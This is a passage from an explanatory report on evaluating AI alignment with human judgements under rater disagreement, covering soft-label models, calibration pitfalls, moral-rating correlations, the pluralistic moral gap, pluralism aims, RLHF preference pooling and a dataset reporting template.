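| Test | Categories | Individual model | Soft-label model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on individual labels | 5 | 84% | 46% |
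| Accuracy on individual labels | 17 | 44% | 29% |
| Cross-entropy for soft labels (lower is better) | 5 | 1.402 | 1.341 |
| Cross-entropy for soft labels (lower is better) | 17 | 2.947 | 2.265 |
| Manhattan distance for soft labels (lower is better) | 5 | 0.367 | 0.547 |
| Manhattan distance for soft labels (lower is better) | 17 | 1.187 | 0.878 |

The soft-label model predicted the distribution better on both measures when there were 17 categories. With five, which approach did better depended on the measure, so a paper that reported only one measure could have supported either approach, depending on which it chose. For this reason, *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) argues that researchers should not treat any one measure as best for every purpose.

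Inconsistency among the raters' own labels seems to explain the failures better than a shortage of examples does. The individual model did about equally well on raters with an average of 93 training labels and those with 540. It learned that one rater preferred to see contrasts between passages, but it struggled with two others who often chose "no relation" when an item was difficult. That habit is hard to predict from the text because it depends on whether the rater feels stuck.

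The model also did worst on raters who often disagreed with the majority. With 17 categories, its accuracy was 25% for them and 44% for those closest to the majority. Some of the raters who often disagreed may have been careless, but the result suggests that individual prediction may not protect minority views, since average accuracy can be respectable even when the model predicts poorly for the people who hold them.

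### Why ordinary calibration tests mislead

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups. Accuracy normally means agreement with the majority label.

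Measuring calibration error against the majority's answer gives the wrong result when people disagree. Suppose subscribers split 60–40 on every comment, and a model correctly assigns 60% probability to the majority's answer. Its top answer always matches the majority's, so its accuracy is 100% but its confidence is 60%, for a calibration error of 0.40. A second model that gives the same answers with 100% confidence has an error of zero.

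Baan and colleagues showed the same problem on ChaosNLI's SNLI items. An oracle that predicted the exact share of people who chose each answer had a calibration error of 0.25, compared with 0.14 for RoBERTa, although RoBERTa matched the majority on only 74% of the items.

Developers often improve calibration by temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same rule. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the share of probability on the wrong answers fell only from 26% to 22%. The model made fewer severe errors but also matched people closely on fewer items.

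Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, found that this adjustment can even make a model worse. In artificial data where labels split 70–30 on one group of examples, temperature scaling lowered the calibration error against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against labels drawn at random from the split from 6.26% to 9.64%. The adjustment made the model more confident about examples on which 30% of labels differed from the majority.

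Their remedy is to adjust the model using individual labels or the full soft label. On all four benchmarks they tested, including CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, one randomly drawn label per example worked as well as the full distribution. This result is encouraging for projects that can't afford large panels, but it applies to a simple adjustment across a whole dataset, not to learning how people divide on a particular item.

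Tao and colleagues apply the usual calibration test to randomly drawn labels, much as Resnick and colleagues score against one rater at a time. A model that predicts 60% on a comment with a 60–40 split then gets full credit. But errors on different comments can cancel out. If 40% of people find one comment offensive and 80% find another offensive, a model that predicts 60% for both is calibrated on average but off by 20 points on each. Baan and colleagues measure the distance on every item before averaging. This would reveal both errors, but it requires enough raters to estimate each item's true split.

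## Stating what "aligned with people" means

After choosing the people, the target and the score, a developer still has to describe the result in words. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) found a widely reported correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's average ratings, and called the two "extremely well aligned". *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (Axios, 2023) said the model's responses "correlated 95% with human ones", which readers could easily misread as agreement on 95 questions out of 100.

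### What the 0.95 correlation measures

Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate 464 moral scenarios, such as yelling at a server or stealing a parking space, after showing it 16 others with people's ratings as examples. They then compared each of its ratings with the average human rating. The scenarios came from five earlier studies.

Their short article doesn't describe the people who gave the ratings, so readers have to look them up in those studies. For one of the five, *Impression formation stimuli*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2022) recruited 400 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person rated 40 of 160 statements from −4 (very morally bad) to 4 (very morally good), which gave 100 ratings per statement. Within this sample, Dillion and colleagues found correlations above 0.93 for each gender and age group, but those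 correlations don't cover people in other countries. They expect language models to be most accurate about Western English speakers.

Averaging removed the disagreement. The table shows two pairs of statements from Mickelberg and colleagues' study. The standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings were spread.

| Behaviour | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned a bookshelf and picked items up off the floor | 1.00 | 1.21 |
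| Forgave a partner who had been cheating for two years | 1.02 | 1.95 |
| Broke a friend's expensive vase and refused to replace it | −2.34 | 1.29 |
| Took $50 from a wallet they found and left the wallet on the floor | −2.35 | 1.88 |

A model that rates both the tidying and the forgiving at 1 matches both averages, although people were much more divided about the forgiving.

Correlation also ignores differences in level. If a model rated every scenario one point higher than people did, the correlation would still be 1. And when scenarios range from terrible to admirable, even a crude system can correlate highly with people. Suppose a system gave −3 to every statement that people rated −1 or lower on average, 3 to every statement they rated 1 or higher, and 0 to the rest. On Mickelberg and colleagues' 160 statements, its ratings would correlate 0.96 with the human averages. The other four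 studies used different scenarios, but a correlation of 0.95 may show little more than that GPT-3.5 can tell good behaviour from bad and neutral.

By a rough calculation from the same 160 statements, one person's ratings would correlate about 0.88 with everyone's average, and the average of three people's ratings about 0.95. GPT-3.5 therefore seems to predict the average better than a typical person does, as o3 did in *HumanAgencyBench*, but it may not capture how people differ.

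A later study again found a high correlation, but also large errors. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises this work by Matthew Grizzard, whose earlier scenarios were among Dillion and colleagues' sources. His team compared GPT-4o and the same version of GPT-3.5 with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 situations. The models' ratings differed clearly from people's on 52 of the 60. They tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better.

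One model used nine different scores and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Averaging explains part of this difference, since a single person rating in whole numbers would also use few scores.

### When a few words change the meaning

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested whether the correlation held after small changes to the scenarios. They rewrote 30 of the 464 scenarios, keeping most of the words but changing the meaning. They then asked 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the rewritten versions.

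| Behaviour | People's average | GPT-4o mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Set traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 |
| Set traps to kill rats | 1.24 | −1.59 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigned to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |

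Four models' ratings correlated 0.97 to 0.99 with people's on the original scenarios, but 0.46 to 0.64 on the rewritten ones. One of the four, Centaur, did no better than the model it was based on, even though its developers had trained it on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

Schröder and colleagues made the test deliberately hard by writing changes to catch models that rely on familiar wording. Some of the rewritten scenarios are strange, such as closing an elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in. People's average ratings were also closer together for the rewritten scenarios, which lowers a correlation even if the model's errors stay the same size. Newer and larger models may well notice the changes. Still, rating rats like cats or a shave like a humiliation is a real error, and the original correlation of 0.95 did not reveal it.

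People's answers to the last scenario also varied much more than GPT-4o mini's. Their ratings of the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of 2.93, which is very large on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with 0.07 for GPT-4o mini's ratings over ten attempts.

Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that when a model gives a surprising verdict on a new scenario, researchers need to ask people to find out whether they would share it or the model has misread the scenario. They add that a model's answers can go out of date as moral opinion changes.

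Dillion and colleagues were more careful than their title suggests. They expected models to supplement human participants, for example by testing questions before a study. They also warned that a language model can stand in for only one participant, because it tends to reduce a range of judgements to the most common opinion.

The 0.95 correlation supports only the claim that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 short scenarios rose and fell with the average ratings from five earlier studies. Researchers have to compare whole distributions of ratings to find out whether a model also reflects people's disagreements.

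### The pluralistic moral gap

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict, such as refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school, and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters give a verdict and usually explain it.

Models may have seen such posts in training, so the researchers had GPT-4o mini retell each one in different words. They kept only the 7.2% of posts that the model never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, or 32 per dilemma on average. They asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given, and measured the gap between the shares of human and model verdicts that were "acceptable". If 60% of the human verdicts and 95% of a model's verdicts are "acceptable", the gap is 35 percentage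 points.

The best individual models, from OpenAI, had an average gap of about 25 points. A panel that combined all the models' answers did slightly better, at 22. The models came close to people when at least 90% of commenters agreed. On the most evenly split dilemmas, the gap grew to about 34 points for OpenAI's models and 30 for the panel. Even the best models often gave nearly the same verdict every time, usually "acceptable".

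Chance explains part of this growth but leaves most of the 34 points unexplained. With 32 verdicts on each side, even a model that imitated the commenters perfectly would typically differ from them by about 10 points on an evenly split dilemma and by about 4 when 95% of people agree.

The overall average is much less informative than the results at each level of agreement. The dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas at five levels, from 50–60% to 90–100%, so a system that ignored the dilemmas and always split its verdicts evenly would also have an average gap of about 25 points. It would be about 5 points off on the most contested dilemmas and 45 off on the clearest, whereas the real models did best on the clear ones.

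The people and the models also read different texts. Commenters saw the original post and could read other people's comments, while the models received only the retelling. Some of the gap may come from details the retelling left out.

#### A narrower range of values

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons behind the verdicts. They used a language model to identify the values in each explanation and sorted those values into 60 categories. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions, compared with 35.2% of people's. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

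Models and people shared nine of their ten most common values, so the models' answers drew mostly on familiar values. Less common concerns, such as inclusivity and communication, appeared less often in the models' answers than in people's. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because dozens of people will give more varied reasons than one model answering the same question dozens of times. The difference still matters to a person who asks one model for advice, because they will get that model's usual reasons.

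The researchers then gave the models a different set of values for each answer, drawn from those people had mentioned when discussing similar topics. The average gap fell from the panel's 22 points to 8, and the top ten values' share of mentions fell to 51.3%. On the most contested dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. The average is better evidence than the result on contested dilemmas, because always splitting the verdicts evenly would do about as well on those dilemmas but would give an average gap of 25 points.

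Because the values came from the same dataset as the test, it's unclear how well the method would work on another group's dilemmas. The method also makes a model's answers vary between attempts, which doesn't help a user who asks once.

### Three things a pluralistic model might do

A user who asks a single question and a researcher who wants to predict survey results need different things from a model. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims that "aligned with people" can cover.

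One sense of "aligned with people" is that a model presents the range of reasonable answers to a question. This is called Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is some evidence for it or a significant part of the population agrees with it. This approach suits advice because it shows users considerations they may have missed. But somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a model that lists a fringe view beside a well-supported one can make them look equally credible.

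**Adapting to a stated view.** A steerable model answers faithfully from a perspective someone specifies, such as a school of philosophy or the values of a religious community. Steerability is useful for personal assistants and creative writing. The danger is stereotyping, as when the model that answered as a Russian exaggerated Russians' disapproval of sex outside marriage.

**Matching a population's distribution.** A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a specified population does. Researchers need such a model to try out a survey or simulate public opinion. But it will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people in that population hold it. A general chatbot also has no obvious population to match.

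A model can meet one of these aims without meeting the others. In the earlier example, 60% of people call lying to protect a loved one's feelings acceptable and 40% call it wrong.

| How the model answers | Presents the range? | Adapts to a stated view? | Matches the 60–40 split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains both views every time, even when the user asks for one | Yes | No | No |
| Says "acceptable" in 60% of conversations and "wrong" in 40%, whatever the user's values | No | No | Yes |
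| Follows any view the user states, and otherwise says "acceptable" | No | Yes | No |

The second model would predict a survey perfectly but give advice poorly, because the answer a user received would depend on chance. Russo and colleagues tested only whether models match a distribution. They acknowledge that most users see a single reply, and suggest that a reply combining several moral perspectives might serve them better.

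Developers can also train models for a particular aim, such as presenting several views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this with one small model. An earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to summarise their answers.

#### The population still has to be named

Even a clear aim leaves open whose judgements count. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, combine the three aims with three kinds of reference population: a whole population, a country or region, and a social group. They use an invented case of two equally large groups to show why the choice of population matters.

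| | People choosing option A | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% |

The model matches the whole population exactly but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. A developer could truthfully call it perfectly aligned with the population, although it would badly misrepresent members of either group.

Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that clearly stated both an aim and a human reference population. Some papers tested more than one combination of aim and population, for a total of 38 combinations. Only four of the 38 concerned presenting a range of views, and all four were for whole populations. Under their search rules, they found no test of whether a model covers the range of reasonable views within a particular country or social group. A developer who claims that a model does this therefore has little earlier work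 to build on.

### What happens when developers pool preferences

Developers often train assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), without choosing between the three aims. Raters compare two replies to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model to score replies so that the scores predict which one raters will prefer. The usual formula is:

chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

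The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that get high scores. Each reply has only one score, so the formula can't represent a reply that half of the raters love and half hate, and it treats their disagreement as random noise.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) shows that when raters differ for reasons that the data don't record, such as their income or values, the reward model implicitly ranks replies by a Borda count. In this voting method, each voter ranks the options and gives each one a point for every option ranked below it.

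Suppose a user asks whether to lie to a friend about her terrible novel. Five raters consider three replies:

- **Reply A** says that the lie is fine.
- **Reply B** explains both sides.
- **Reply C** says that the lie is wrong.

Three raters prefer A to B and B to C. The other two prefer B to C and C to A.

| Reply | Points from the three raters | Points from the two raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
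| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

Reply B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so B ranks first even though three of the five raters prefer A to either alternative. A reward model trained on all five raters' choices for every pair of replies would also give B the highest score.

B may be the better compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second while two raters rank A last. But the developer never decided to prefer compromises to majority favourites.

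The outcome also depends on which replies the developer shows to raters. Without C, reply A would beat B by three votes to two, so including C changes the winner even though nobody ranks it first.

#### Strong preferences count for too little

A Borda count also tends to give too little weight to very strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of students asking about financial aid, where a low-income minority cares a lot about information on Pell Grants, a form of US government aid.

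Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the information is worth 10 points to 20% of students, and a shorter reply without it is worth 1 point to the other 80%. Including the information is then worth 2 points per student on average (0.2 × 10), and leaving it out is worth 0.8 (0.8 × 1). But each comparison records only which reply a student prefers, so the shorter reply wins 80% of the time, and the reward model learns to score replies without the information higher.

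It's hard to know whether 10 points for one person means ten times as much as 1 point for another, and developers can't even attempt that comparison if they record only which reply each rater chose. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score, which would at least show that raters' preferences vary.

The comparison with voting has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write an enormous number of replies and keeps changing as developers collect more data. The example of the three replies is therefore a simplification, but it still shows that pooling preferences involves choosing a voting rule, even if the developer doesn't think of it that way.

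Sorensen and colleagues also report early evidence, from their own experiments and other work, that standard alignment methods can make a model's distribution of answers less like a population's. We should expect this if training rewards the highest-scoring reply and does not reward reproducing the spread of people's answers.

#### Who supplies the preferences

A voting rule can't make up for the absence of people who never took part. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released the PRISM dataset in 2024 to broaden participation and record who gave each rating. It contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. It links each person's ratings to a survey about their background and views, and includes samples designed to represent the UK and US populations. Researchers can therefore ask how the results would change if different people had supplied the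 ratings, which they can't do with pooled comparisons.

A second problem is that raters can only choose between the replies they see. If both replies express the same values, a rater who holds different ones has no way to show it. Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed representative samples totaling 15,000 people from five countries and found that people's preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 leading models. For their Community Alignment dataset, they generated replies that differed more, then collected almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries.

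PRISM mainly helps developers find out whose preferences they have collected, and Community Alignment gives raters a wider choice of responses. Neither provides a way to combine preferences that conflict.

### Does recording a view give it standing?

Perspectivists think researchers should keep raters' differing labels, but some labels may not deserve to be kept. One objection is that if a rater who thinks racism is a myth labels a racist comment harmless, keeping that label treats prejudice as just another perspective, as entitled to influence the model as the views of the people the comment insults.

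Perspectivists can reply that a dataset, like an opinion poll, can record a view without endorsing it. Discarding unusual labels would also exclude the judgments of people who notice what others miss. Fleisig and colleagues point out that a rater whose label is far from the average is biased only in the statistical sense. If that rater belongs to the group a comment insults and understands the comment better than the other raters do, the average may reflect the other raters' prejudice.

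The reply is right about recording, but people who later use the dataset may train a model on every label. If they want the model to match a distribution of answers, the rater's view gets influence in proportion to how many people share it. If they want it to present reasonable answers, they can exclude the view as unreasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could combine these aims by limiting the distribution to reasonable answers.

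Somebody must then decide where reasonable disagreement ends. For a picture of a painted bird, Fleisig and colleagues would accept both "painting" and "bird" but not "cat". For hate speech, people disagree about where the limits are. Fleisig and colleagues argue that researchers should state their limits and give reasons for discarding labels, because nobody can challenge an unstated rule. Majority voting doesn't avoid the problem, since a prejudice shared by most raters will determine the label.

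So a view gains standing when people use the record without limits, not when it is recorded. The objection supports publishing those limits with the data, but it is a poor reason to keep only the majority's label.

#### Costs to the people who answer

Another objection concerns harm to the raters. A developer who wants the views of a small minority may ask the same few people to read a lot of abuse aimed at them, even if the finished product hardly benefits them. Detailed profiles also make members of small groups easier to identify. Fleisig and colleagues suggest developing methods that need fewer labels and letting communities keep control of their data. These measures would reduce the harms, but they take time, and researchers are often under pressure to collect data quickly.

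#### Why personal models don't settle the matter

Giving every user a personalised model would not remove the need for agreement. Personalisation works well for some differences, such as how technical an explanation should be, but a model that adapts to everything a user believes could also support misinformation. Developers would still have to decide which views a model should adapt to, which raises the same dispute about limits.

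Many decisions, such as whether the news site deletes a comment, also affect more than one person. Fleisig and colleagues cite Edenberg and Wood's argument that people can find fair terms for living together without agreeing on values. They add that some conflicts disappear when a system has more options. If one rater wants a non-discriminatory reply and another wants a short one, a short, non-discriminatory reply should satisfy both. No such reply exists for people who disagree about whether the lie about the novel is wrong.

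### A reporting template

A developer can make "aligned with people" precise by answering a fixed set of questions. Several come from Fleisig and colleagues, who advise researchers documenting a dataset to report how they selected raters, how many items each rater labelled, which raters they removed and what limits they set on acceptable answers.

Raters' answers also depend on exactly what they are asked. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less likely to say that someone had broken a rule, such as a dress code, than to say that the facts that would count as a violation were present. A report should therefore include what raters knew about how their answers would be used.

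The template below is filled in for *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the comparison for? | To describe how well models reproduce the spread of people's moral judgements, without treating those judgements as correct |
| What is the reference population? | "Humans", with no narrower definition |
| Who was in the rater pool? | Reddit users who chose to comment on posts from July to December 2024 |
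| What did they judge? | 1,618 everyday dilemmas, in almost equal numbers at five levels of agreement |
| Did people and models see the same thing? | No. People read the original posts, and models read retellings by GPT-4o mini |
| How many judgements were there per item? | 32 on average |
| What did the researchers leave out? | Verdicts other than the two main ones (1.4%), and posts that GPT-4o mini recognised as coming from the forum |
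| What was the target? | The share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable |
| What was the score? | The gap between the human and model shares, in percentage points |
| What would a perfect imitator score? | About 10 points on evenly split dilemmas, by the rough calculation above |
| How did the result vary with agreement? | Small gaps when at least 90% agreed, and about 34 points for OpenAI's models on the most evenly split dilemmas |
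| Which aim did it test? | Matching a distribution |
| What claim does it support? | "The best of ten models came close to Reddit commenters' verdicts on everyday dilemmas when nearly all the commenters agreed, but not when they were divided." |
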